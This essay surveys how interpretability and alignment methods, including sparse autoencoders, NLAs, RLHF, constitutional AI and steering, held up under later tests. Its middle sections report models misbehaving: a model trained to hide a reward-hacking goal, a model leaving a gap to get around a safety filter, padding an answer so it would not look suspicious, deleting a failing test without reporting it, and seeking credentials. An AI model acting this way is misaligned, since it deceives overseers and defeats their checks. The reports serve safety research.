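The team considered several explanations for the result. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model. In that case, even a perfect SAE would not capture it well in a few features. The SAEs may also have missed or distorted some of the relevant concepts. Accidental patterns may have their own features, and a probe limited to a few features could easily rely on those instead. The team guessed that several of these explanations were true. Better training might fix missing or distorted features, but it wouldn't help if the concept was too complicated.

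A commenter on the post thought the comparison was unfair to SAEs. An SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, so its features contain less information than the activations they came from. The commenter also suggested that the model's concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from the one people used to label the data. An SAE could then score worse because it captured the model's concept correctly, while an ordinary probe would learn whatever matched the labels. The commenter proposed predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it would refuse after reading part of a prompt.

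That would be a better test of whether SAEs reveal how a model thinks. But catching harmful requests requires a detector that matches people's definition of harm, so DeepMind's experiment was a fair test for that purpose.

The ordinary probe's score of 0.999 also left almost no room for improvement, so an SAE probe could realistically tie at best. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that linear probes are good at this task than that SAEs are bad in general. The team was surprised by how well the simple probes did.

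Smith and colleagues named several other limits:

- People disagree about what counts as harmful, so the concept may be unusually vague. The team pointed out that this makes it harder to explain why the ordinary probe generalised so well.
- The experiment may have been too noisy to detect differences between the ways of fine-tuning an SAE, and a larger dataset might have revealed some.
- The model seemed to gather the relevant information near the end of the user's message. SAEs may have more of an advantage when the information is spread through a long text.
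- The team couldn't confidently extend the result to other kinds of unfamiliar data. In hindsight, it was no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should have won.

The SAEs had also helped the ordinary probe. In an early version of the training data, all the harmful prompts were instructions, while the harmless ones included questions, so a probe could use question marks as a shortcut. The team discovered this through an SAE feature for question marks and removed the shortcut before the final comparison. The team thought it could probably have found such problems without SAEs, given more time.

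### A hundred and thirteen datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues had published a broader comparison in February 2025, using 113 datasets, many much harder than DeepMind's task. In one, the task was to tell whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page, and in another, whether one sentence logically followed from another. They expected ordinary probes to do better when there was plenty of clean data, so they also created four difficult conditions in which readable features might help.

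| Condition | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Little data | They cut the training set from 1,024 examples to as few as two |
| Unbalanced data | They varied the share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95% |
| Wrong labels | They flipped up to half of the training labels at random |
| Shifted data | They used translated, altered or more extreme test examples in eight datasets |

The researchers tested whether SAE probes would improve the results of someone who already had five ordinary methods and picked the best one for each task. This person would choose using separate validation data, because training many SAE probes and reporting whichever scored best on the test data could easily make SAEs look good. Under normal conditions, the person would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and their average test result would have been slightly worse than without SAE probes.

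SAE probes didn't bring a meaningful improvement with little data or unbalanced data either. Choosing between probes on validation data doesn't work when those data are mislabelled or differ from the test data, so for those two conditions the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with an ordinary probe. The ordinary probe did better on average in both.

In one of the shifted datasets, the task was to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room", and one SAE feature seemed to represent exactly that. The feature scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. It responded strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one, though a person reading its description would have expected it to work in any language.

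The researchers also used a language model to remove features that looked irrelevant to the task. This helped a little in two of the three cases they tried, but not nearly enough to make up for the drop on shifted data. So the main problem was probably that the relevant features didn't generalise, not that the probes had chosen irrelevant ones.

Newer SAEs didn't clearly solve the problem. The researchers compared eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer ones did slightly better under normal conditions, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Designers had spent much of that time making reconstructions more accurate, so the result is further evidence that accurate reconstruction was a poor guide to usefulness.

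### Gains that disappeared

Several early results in this study favoured SAEs until Kantamneni and colleagues improved the baseline. The gain from giving SAE probes the whole text shrank by more than half once ordinary probes were given it too. They thought a weak baseline might also explain an earlier report from Anthropic, in which SAE probes had a slight advantage. Anthropic's baseline used the whole text but took the highest value of each activation separately, which works poorly because single activations rarely have a clear meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues instead trained a probe that learned how much weight to give each part of the text. Anthropic had also used only one dataset, which may have been one of the few that suit SAEs.

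The researchers got a similar result when they looked for flaws in their data. In a set of human and AI-written texts, an SAE feature that responded to punctuation distinguished the two surprisingly well. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space, so a probe could succeed without learning anything about AI writing. An ordinary probe would have revealed the same flaw, though at first only SAEs seemed able to. When the researchers ran the ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation.

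Another feature responded to ungrammatical sentences, including some that a well-known grammar dataset labels as correct. The combined vote of three language models differed from the dataset's label for 25% of the 1,000 sentences checked. An ordinary probe could also find many of these suspicious sentences, but the single SAE feature still had an advantage. On sentences whose labels appeared wrong, it was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe trained on the original labels.

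The researchers described their study as one carefully tested piece of evidence rather than a rejection of SAEs as a whole. They acknowledged that probing is only a proxy for usefulness, and that even a model's true features might give probes just a small advantage. They also used the layer where ordinary probes performed best, which may have slightly favoured the baseline, but SAEs would have needed a much larger benefit from a different layer to change the overall result.

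### Steering and unlearning

Researchers had hoped to use SAEs not only for detection but also to steer a model by strengthening the feature for a concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making two Gemma 2 models bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated instructions. A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c), which is zero if any of them is zero. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, while a fluent answer that mentions the bridge but ignores the instruction gets 0.

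SAEs averaged 0.165, compared with 0.894 for asking for the concept in the prompt. Poor labels partly explain the gap. The concepts came from automatically written descriptions of SAE features, which often describe particular words and miss broader ideas. If a description is wrong, strengthening the feature pushes the model towards something other than the requested concept. Wu and colleagues acknowledged this. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) later showed that SAEs with better-chosen and better-labelled features could come close to a light form of fine-tuning, though not to prompting.

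Researchers also tried using SAEs for unlearning, the removal of chosen knowledge from a model. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) identified features related to biological weapons and held them at fixed values, hoping to suppress that knowledge. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, this was less effective than existing methods. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

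These studies covered quite different tasks, so one badly chosen task is unlikely to explain all the disappointing results. But the researchers were not all independent of one another. Conmy belonged to the DeepMind team that ran the experiment on harmful requests, and two other members of that team co-wrote the study of 113 datasets. When the team explained its decision, it named three parallel studies with negative results, on probing, unlearning and steering. Of these, only *AxBench* had no author from the team.

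### What DeepMind decided

Smith and colleagues called their own results disheartening but said that these wouldn't have changed the team's direction on their own. They thought no single negative result should change anyone's mind much, because researchers didn't yet know which tasks suited SAEs. The lack of successes worried them more. They argued that if SAEs were a major advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find convincing cases where SAEs beat simpler methods. Most of the clear successes were narrow, such as preventing a model from writing regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text.

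The team decided to give lower priority, at least in the short term, to research on understanding and improving SAEs themselves. It planned to spend more time comparing models, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering.

The team kept SAEs as one of its tools and explicitly rejected the view that they are useless. It said it wasn't committing to giving up on them and expected them to remain useful in some situations. It was particularly hopeful about exploratory debugging, in which researchers investigate a strange failure without knowing its cause. The same post included advice on training SAEs for chat models and a new training penalty to suppress features that are active on a large share of text and often make little sense.

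The team was much more pessimistic about the larger hope that SAEs and related techniques would transform interpretability. It thought this was unlikely to happen any time soon and might never happen. It still considered future SAE research valuable, but wanted researchers to stop concentrating on reconstruction scores. It suggested they instead take a known flaw, find out why it happens, and check whether a change fixes it. One encouraging example was Matryoshka SAEs, a design that greatly reduced a problem in which a general feature fails to activate in some cases because a more specific feature covers them. The team said it might return to SAEs if it found an important question it could make progress on, or if somebody solved some of the main problems with SAEs.

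As a decision about one team's time, this seems proportionate to the evidence. The team only needed to show that its researchers could probably do more good elsewhere, not that SAEs would never work. Other groups with different skills or aims could reasonably accept all the results and make a different choice.

### A job the experiments left out

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued in the comments under the post that people who had expected SAEs to give a complete and accurate account of a model had good reason to become much less optimistic. He had thought of SAEs as a way of sorting activations into rough but useful groups, so the results changed his view less.

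He thought interpretability was most promising where researchers lack the data to isolate what they care about. In an earlier study, he and his colleagues had used a classifier that guessed people's occupations from short biographies and relied too much on gender. If all the examples of one occupation are men and all the examples of another are women, an ordinary probe can't learn to tell gender from occupation using the labels. But researchers can read the descriptions of the SAE features that the classifier uses and remove those that seem to be about gender.

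This task differs from those DeepMind and Kantamneni and colleagues tested, because their ordinary probes had labels for the concept they were supposed to detect. But a simple baseline, deleting certain words from the biographies, worked well here too, and Marks said this made him less confident that the SAE method would succeed on harder problems. In reply, another commenter doubted that researchers would often face such a shortage of data if they put as much effort into collecting it as into interpretability.

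The shortage is most plausible for questions that people can't answer themselves. Marks's example was separating a model's tendency to report what it thinks is correct from a tendency to report what people think is correct. CCS failed to solve this problem, and none of the experiments behind DeepMind's decision tested SAEs on it.

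## Sparse autoencoders after the 2025 decision

When Google DeepMind's team moved away from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), it made an exception for exploratory debugging. Anthropic, whose researchers had helped make the method popular, kept using SAEs for much the same purpose. Anthropic's reports are the best place to look for evidence that DeepMind's decision was premature. Meanwhile, researchers elsewhere found new reasons to doubt how much SAEs reveal about a model.

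### A game with a hidden objective

The earliest of these reports, Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, came out in March 2025, the same month as DeepMind's decision. One group of researchers trained a model with a secret goal, and four teams looked for it. DeepMind's team later used this experiment as an example of a proxy task.

The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. During training, a chatbot's answers are usually scored by a reward model, a second AI system that imitates human judgement. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it. They taught the Claude model that reward models really make these mistakes and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It then exploited the other five without being trained to, which suggests that it had learned the general goal of getting high scores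 from reward models. The researchers also trained it never to admit this goal.

After exploring the model freely, each team received one example of the model's odd behaviour and had to explain the cause and list the other behaviours that had the same cause. Three of the four teams succeeded, and the fourth was the only one without access to the training data. Some teams used SAEs, including the best team, where a single researcher found the crucial documents in 90 minutes.

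That team gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and searched the SAE features that became active. One feature was also active on training documents about the invented mistakes. Once a team had those documents, it could get the full list by reading them or by asking the model what it knew about reward models.

This success surprised Anthropic at first because the SAE seemed to have extracted something the model was hiding. But the sentence and the documents are both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so the researchers tried semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. It found the documents equally well. The 90-minute result is therefore not evidence that SAEs are better than semantic search.

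SAEs did better on a harder question. Suppose an auditor wants to know why a model added chocolate to an omelette recipe. A semantic search for the recipe finds only other recipes. But some of the SAE features active while the model wrote the recipe concerned mistakes by reward models, and the researchers could change whether the model added chocolate by switching these features on and off. This is good evidence that SAEs can do something semantic search can't.

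However, semantic search wasn't the only simple method the teams used. They also prefilled the start of the model's answer, which got it to write that it was avoiding the subject of reward models. When the researchers made the model write both sides of a conversation, the user's side sometimes included revealing questions. Anthropic concluded that its work didn't yet show whether interpretability helps audits in practice. It also warned against drawing strong conclusions from how the four teams compared, partly because there may be no small set of documents that fully explains a real flaw.

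### SAEs in the Claude Mythos Preview system card

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected partners that April, includes a long analysis of the model's activations. Anthropic used SAEs to look for worrying behaviour during training and to investigate individual cases.

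The search began with a list of concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). For each concept, an automated system built pairs of contrasting texts, which the researchers used to find matching SAE features. They regularly sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% compared with a reference set. A Claude-based system then grouped the flagged transcripts so that the researchers could remove uninteresting groups, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying of the remaining groups.

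In one flagged episode, a faulty task required the model to delete some files but gave it no tool to do so. The model emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while it considered this. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that training on such episodes might teach the model to ignore restrictions. Anthropic fixed some of the problems it found this way, but never trained the model directly on the features' activity. Doing so might have taught the model to hide whatever the features detect.

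The features were most informative when they differed from the model's written reasoning. In one case, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission into a script. The model agreed with the filter, then left a gap in the script and a comment telling the user to add the permission later. Features for evasion and secrecy were active as it wrote the comment, although the text didn't mention hiding or evading anything.

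In another case, the model was supposed to avoid some database records that contained the answer to its task, but it wrote too broad a search and saw the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. The model then submitted the answer with a wider margin of error so that it wouldn't look suspicious. It had written down its reasons for widening the margin, so the features were mainly useful as evidence about the search.

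### How Anthropic checked the features

Anthropic compared the features with an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. For the blocked permission, the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. The secrecy features showed that the model was getting around a check, but not that it thought this was wrong. A researcher who read only the features' names could easily have concluded that the model was being knowingly dishonest.

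The researchers also tested the effects of weakening and strengthening features. In one session, the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials it wasn't meant to have. Weakening a feature for unsafe code stopped most of this behaviour, and the model did the task by ordinary means. Strengthening the feature also reduced the behaviour, because the model recognised the danger and refused to continue. In some other settings, moderate strengthening made misbehaviour more common, and further strengthening led mostly to refusals.

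So the feature clearly affected behaviour, but nobody could have predicted the direction of the effect from its name. This may be a common problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same features in many contexts and compared the changes in a model's output. In all three SAE designs they tested, few features changed the output in a consistent direction.

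The SAE also missed an awareness of being graded that the verbalizer seemed to find. The model had to make five failing software tests pass without changing any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and didn't mention this in its report. At about 10% of the tokens, the verbalizer's descriptions referred to somebody grading the work, although the model never mentioned grading. SAE features for deliberate rule-breaking were active, but none for awareness of a grader were. Anthropic suspected that its SAE was too small to have learned such a feature.

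So the absence of a suspicious feature is weak evidence that nothing suspicious is happening. The verbalizer is an imperfect standard too, because its output sometimes includes made-up details. Anthropic also didn't test whether the apparent thoughts about grading influenced the model's behavior.

These cases make it plausible that SAEs are useful to experienced investigators, but they don't show that SAEs are better than simpler tools. The search of training transcripts is the clearest example. Anthropic chose most of the concepts in advance and built contrasting texts for each, and it could have used the same texts to make ordinary probes. Probes had beaten SAEs at detecting known concepts in 2025. Anthropic doesn't report whether SAEs or probes found more real problems, or whether a language model reading the transcripts would have found the same ones.

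A simple method did work better when Anthropic tried to explain why some kinds of misbehaviour had become more common during training. Anthropic had difficulty tracing the changes to particular features, but searching the training data for key phrases sometimes turned up examples that had rewarded the behaviour.

### Valuable but unwieldy

Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) described SAEs as "a valuable tool" for studying safety-related behaviour. Researchers usually start from a worrying transcript, identify the important features in it, and use those features to monitor other transcripts or trace the causes of the behaviour.

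The same update describes this work as slow. An SAE produces a separate set of features for every token, so even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of activations. Many of them concern grammar or word choice, which safety researchers rarely want to know about.

Members of Anthropic's fellowship programme averaged a model's activations over each turn, meaning everything the user or the model writes before the other replies, and trained an SAE on the averages. If 50 features are active at each token, an ordinary SAE gives 20,000 feature activations for a 400-token turn, while the turn-averaged SAE gives 50.

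In one example, a model said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The correct answer is 88. The strongest features in the ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, but the strongest feature in the turn-averaged SAE was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare turn-averaged SAE features with ordinary ones, using SAEs trained on a 7-billion-parameter open model. When it had to pick the right turn out of ten from the features alone, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, compared with 10% for guessing. But it preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. These results fit the design, since averaging loses the exact words but keeps the general character of the text.

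Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. The scores also only compare SAEs with each other. A language model can summarise a turn by reading it, so the features are worth having only if they show something the summary would miss, and neither score measures whether they do.

### SAEs with random parts

An SAE feature can look meaningful even if training contributed little to it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) investigated this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

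They began with artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers that mixed about 20 features out of a possible 3,200. Earlier experiments with artificial activations, including Conjecture's in 2022, had typically used only about twice as many features as numbers, which makes the features much easier to recover. The researchers trained four SAE designs and measured explained variance, which is 1 if the SAE reconstructs the activations perfectly and 0 if it always outputs their average.

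When every feature was equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. One of these designs found 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of active features at a time, found 99.9% of them.

The researchers then made some features much rarer than others, as in real models. All four designs now explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. The features they found were nearly all common ones. A concept such as a plan to deceive may be rare in a model's training data, so an SAE could miss it and still reconstruct activations well.

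The second investigation used real activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. The researchers compared normal SAEs with versions in which they fixed some of the weights at random values or kept them close to their random starting points.

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
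| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the last test, for example, a successful change would make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

These similar scores are less damaging than they look, because one of the most successful baselines could still learn a lot. It could learn freely when to activate each feature, but its feature directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. If r is the random starting direction and f is a useful direction at right angles to it, then 0.8r + 0.6f meets this condition and has a similarity of 0.6 with f. A purely random direction in this model's 2,304-dimensional space would typically have a similarity of about 0.02 with f.

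SAEs with completely fixed feature directions did worse than fully trained SAEs on some measures. They explained only 58% of the variance, and they scored 0.57 to 0.62 on changing facts, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the fully trained SAEs. But in one setting, both scored 0.70 at detecting concepts from a single feature. When an SAE has more than 70,000 features, some of them will match a common concept by chance.

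Korznikov and colleagues fairly describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of the method. Their experiments don't show that Anthropic's features for secrecy or cheating were meaningless, but they weaken the case that Bricken and colleagues, among others, had based on readability. A feature with a clear description still needs further evidence, such as Anthropic's steering experiments, and those would be more convincing with a partly random SAE for comparison.

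Fabien Roger tried random probes as a baseline for CCS three months after that method appeared. Korznikov and colleagues published their random baselines more than two years after the papers that made SAEs popular. Their experiment doesn't require a very capable model, so researchers could have run something like it much earlier.

### Faulty benchmarks

Designers usually use a set of tests called SAEBench to show that a new SAE is better than earlier ones. Chanin (May 2026) examined six of its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found serious faults in two.

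Chanin first ran each measure five times on the same SAE, changing only the random choices made during the evaluation. The best measures barely changed. But one version of targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether removing features damages one concept without damaging related ones, had an average score of 0.094 and a standard deviation of 0.021. When comparing two single runs, he calculates that the smallest reliable difference is about 3.93 times the standard deviation, which here is 0.083, nearly as large as the average score.

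Chanin then tracked SAEs through training, when a sensible measure should mostly rise. In some versions, targeted probe perturbation and another measure, spurious correlation removal, fell instead. Taken literally, these scores meant that an untrained SAE was better than a trained one.

Finally, he used artificial activations made from 16,384 known features, so that he could compare each score with how well an SAE had recovered them. He trained 35 SAEs and built a perfect one that contained the correct features. On spurious correlation removal at its usual setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one. At another setting, better SAEs tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.64, where −1 would mean a completely reversed order.

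This fault matters for the use of SAEs that Sam Marks defended after DeepMind's announcement. Spurious correlation removal is based on his team's method for making an occupation classifier rely less on gender. If the standard measure of success at this task is unreliable, published scores can't show whether newer SAEs do it better.

The most reliable measure came from the study by Kantamneni and colleagues that had found SAEs disappointing. It uses their 113 datasets, while the older version of the test used five. Faulty benchmarks are therefore a poor explanation for the negative results of 2025. But even this measure did not reliably distinguish small variations on one design, so researchers could have made modest improvements without noticing.

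Chanin thinks better benchmarks are possible and recommends more datasets, among other changes. His audit mostly used one small language model, and he acknowledges that a measure might pass all his checks and still be misleading on real models.

Comparisons between SAEs and other ways of changing a model's behaviour have a similar weakness. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found that the winner can depend on how researchers match the two methods, and that results differ between models.

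### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which could take over much of the exploratory work it uses SAEs for. An NLA describes an activation in ordinary sentences rather than as a list of features. The activation verbalizer in the Mythos Preview system card is one half of an NLA.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with copies of the language model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction and teaches the reconstructor to make better use of them:

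loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation, z is the verbalizer's description and R(z) is the activation the reconstructor produces from z. The formula doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, so the researchers first train them on summaries of ordinary text and then penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far. The trained NLAs explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

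Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see two weaknesses in SAEs that their method avoids. An SAE can describe an activation only by combining features from a fixed list, which may have unpredictable gaps. The missing feature for awareness of a grader is probably one of these gaps. The second weakness is that somebody has to work out what each feature means.

Anthropic tested the new method on the model from its 2025 auditing game, this time with automated auditors. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with NLAs found the model's hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time without access to its training data. Auditors without NLAs succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The system card lacked this sort of comparison, but the model's flaw was artificial and the auditors with NLAs still failed in most attempts.

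The result also helps interpret the original game, in which the teams made their main breakthrough by finding the revealing documents. SAEs may be good at leading an auditor to suspicious training data but much worse at revealing a motive when there is no such data to find.

NLAs also have serious limits. Their descriptions sometimes contain false details. For example, one description of a text about a rabbit and a carrot included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Researchers can check a claim like this against the text, but claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to check. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur in many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

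NLAs also require a lot of compute. An NLA generates hundreds of tokens for each activation it describes, so Anthropic considers it impractical for reading every token of a long transcript or monitoring a model throughout training. SAEs use little enough compute for large-scale monitoring, so it would make sense to use them to select transcripts and then use NLAs to examine the interesting parts. But linear probes also need little compute, and may be better at selecting transcripts.

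### Whether the decision was premature

Most of the later successes are close to the exploratory work that DeepMind's team expected SAEs to remain useful for. They don't show that its decision was wrong, because the team never claimed SAEs were useless.

Peng and colleagues generalize the exception by distinguishing known from unknown concepts. They say this rule reconciles DeepMind's pessimism with the successes, though DeepMind had already allowed for much of it in its own post. They don't rule out SAEs for known concepts, and they point to some increasingly good results there, especially where cost matters.

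The rule fits the evidence reasonably well, but Peng and colleagues worked it out after seeing many of the results. It explains why SAEs do better at discovery than at detection, but not whether they are the best tool for discovery. Semantic search was as good as SAEs at finding the suspicious documents, and NLAs were better than SAEs at finding a hidden motive without those documents.

SAEs have therefore only partly held up. People still use them, but the most prominent reports of their usefulness come from Anthropic, which helped develop the method and so can't test it independently. Anthropic describes its results in detail and is often candid about failures, but the reports mostly lack comparisons with simpler methods.

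The decision seems to have done the field little harm. The premature agreement that can arise in Zollman's model didn't happen, since Anthropic built SAEs into its safety testing and other researchers continued to study their faults. Even DeepMind's team didn't stop working on SAEs completely. It continued its open collection of them with Gemma Scope 2 (2025), and six of the eight people who signed the team's announcement also wrote the technical paper, which is listed among Chanin's references.

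Some improvements may have been delayed or lost because a skilled team was working on other things, though nobody can measure that, and the same people may have achieved more elsewhere. A loss in testing is more likely, because DeepMind's researchers had been unusually willing to compare SAEs with simple methods and could have helped design the comparison that Anthropic's monitoring still needs. In that comparison, researchers would train probes on the same contrasting texts that Anthropic used to find its features, use both methods to flag training transcripts, and count the real problems each method found that a careful reader had missed.

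## Quickly tested methods that stood

Contrast-consistent search and sparse autoencoders both looked weaker once researchers compared them with simpler methods. Training on human preferences, constitutional AI, activation steering and inoculation prompting were simple from the start. Their inventors tested each method when they proposed it, and AI companies were still using all four in 2025 or 2026. The evidence for these methods is uneven, and some of their use goes well beyond what it supports.

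### Learning from human preferences

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (June 2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed a way to train AI systems on tasks that people can judge but can't easily define. They showed a person two clips of an agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict the person's choices, and the agent trained to get high scores from it.

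If the reward model gives the clips total scores of R₁ and R₂, it predicts that the person will prefer the first clip with probability

P = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

If the first clip scores 2 and the second scores 1, the predicted chance that a person chooses the first is about 73%. If the person chooses the second, training lowers the first clip's score and raises the second's.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on about 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. Results on Atari games were more mixed.

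Researchers then applied the method to language models, using written answers instead of clips. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

The main fault, that people were rewarding what looked right to them, was visible from the beginning. OpenAI's 2017 announcement described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to move between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

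In chatbots, the same fault appears as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistake over a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A year later, *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) described sycophancy as a persistent failure.

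Training harder against the reward model can make things worse. Leo Gao, who later defended ambitious interpretability, measured this with two colleagues in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model to stand in for people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they generated many answers and picked the one that a small model scored highest, the large model's score roughly followed

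true score = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's usual ones, and α and β are constants. The true score rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls, although the small model's score keeps rising. This is Goodhart's law again.

Preference training has held up for its stated purpose of getting a system to do what people judge to be good, as many separate groups have confirmed. After nine years of use, it still teaches the model people's errors where they judge badly.

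### Constitutional AI

In December 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in *Constitutional AI* that a model do some of the judging. They wrote a short list of principles and used it in two stages. In the first, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against one of the principles and rewrites it. The researchers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In the second, the model writes two answers to each request, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle. The judge's choices are used to train a reward model, as people's choices were in 2017. The researchers still relied on people to judge helpfulness.

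The first test in "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" compared versions of a 52-billion-parameter model. Crowdworkers made 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness, and judged the models trained on AI labels less harmful than those trained on human labels. Too much training, however, produced scolding answers and stock phrases of reassurance.

A Google team provided independent support for Anthropic's proposal within about a year. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) rated 88% of answers harmless after training on AI preferences, 76% after training on human preferences and 64% after neither. They tested only part of the proposal, because their method left out the stage in which a model criticises and rewrites its answers.

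AI feedback then looked less impressive against a stronger baseline. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) examined following instructions rather than avoiding harm. Earlier studies had often used a weaker model to write the example answers and a stronger one to judge. When the stronger model also wrote the examples, imitating them worked better than the full procedure with AI feedback. Most of the feedback's apparent benefit had come from using the stronger model.

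Anthropic later found a weakness in its harmlessness training. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of this training took place in chats where the model had no tools. Adding tools and more varied instructions to the training substantially reduced misbehaviour when the model acted as an agent, even though the tools were not useful for the requests. The weakness came from the situations Anthropic trained on, so it did not depend on whether the judges were human or AI.

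Anthropic still trains its models on written principles. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution for Claude, and said that Claude uses the document to write training data and rank answers. The independent evidence supports replacing human labels with AI labels, but it is weaker on whether a model comes to hold the principles. That question matters more when the document is long and tries to describe a character.

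### Activation steering

Steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs, without any training. Alexander Turner and colleagues described it in a post in May 2023 and a paper, *Activation Addition*, that August. They ran GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on the word "Love" and then on "Hate", and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. When they added five times the difference to the model's sixth layer, it continued the sentence "I hate you because" with something affectionate.

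In symbols, if h is the list of activations at some layer, the steered version is

h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

where h₊ and h₋ come from the two contrasting texts and c sets the strength. Later versions average the difference over many pairs of texts.

The first demonstrations showed that steering could work, but not how often. About a year later, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) reported substantial limitations even on familiar kinds of data. For some concepts, much of the apparent effect came from accidental biases. Steering vectors often still worked on new kinds of prompt, but for several concepts they failed after a reasonable change of wording.

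*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested seven ways of writing the contrasting prompts. All seven moved the model in the right direction on average, but the effect varied greatly from one input to the next and was often the opposite of the one intended. None of the seven was clearly best.

Steering failures were partly predictable. Steering works better when the differences from separate pairs point the same way. Suppose two pairs give the differences (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Their average is (0.9, 0.3), which has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with each of them. If the second difference is (−0.8, 0.6) instead, the average is (0.1, 0.3) and the similarity drops to 0.32. This average represents neither difference well, so the effect of adding it is hard to predict. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language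 Models* (2026) confirmed that inconsistent direction is the main cause of unreliable steering, and found that variation in the size of the differences matters little.

These results count against steering as a way to control deployed models. Steering has been more useful in investigations, where researchers can check each result. In the best-known success of steering, researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, and its measured misbehaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that the researchers steered with both SAE features related to evaluations and contrasting sentences that called a scenario real or fictional, so SAEs contributed to this success.

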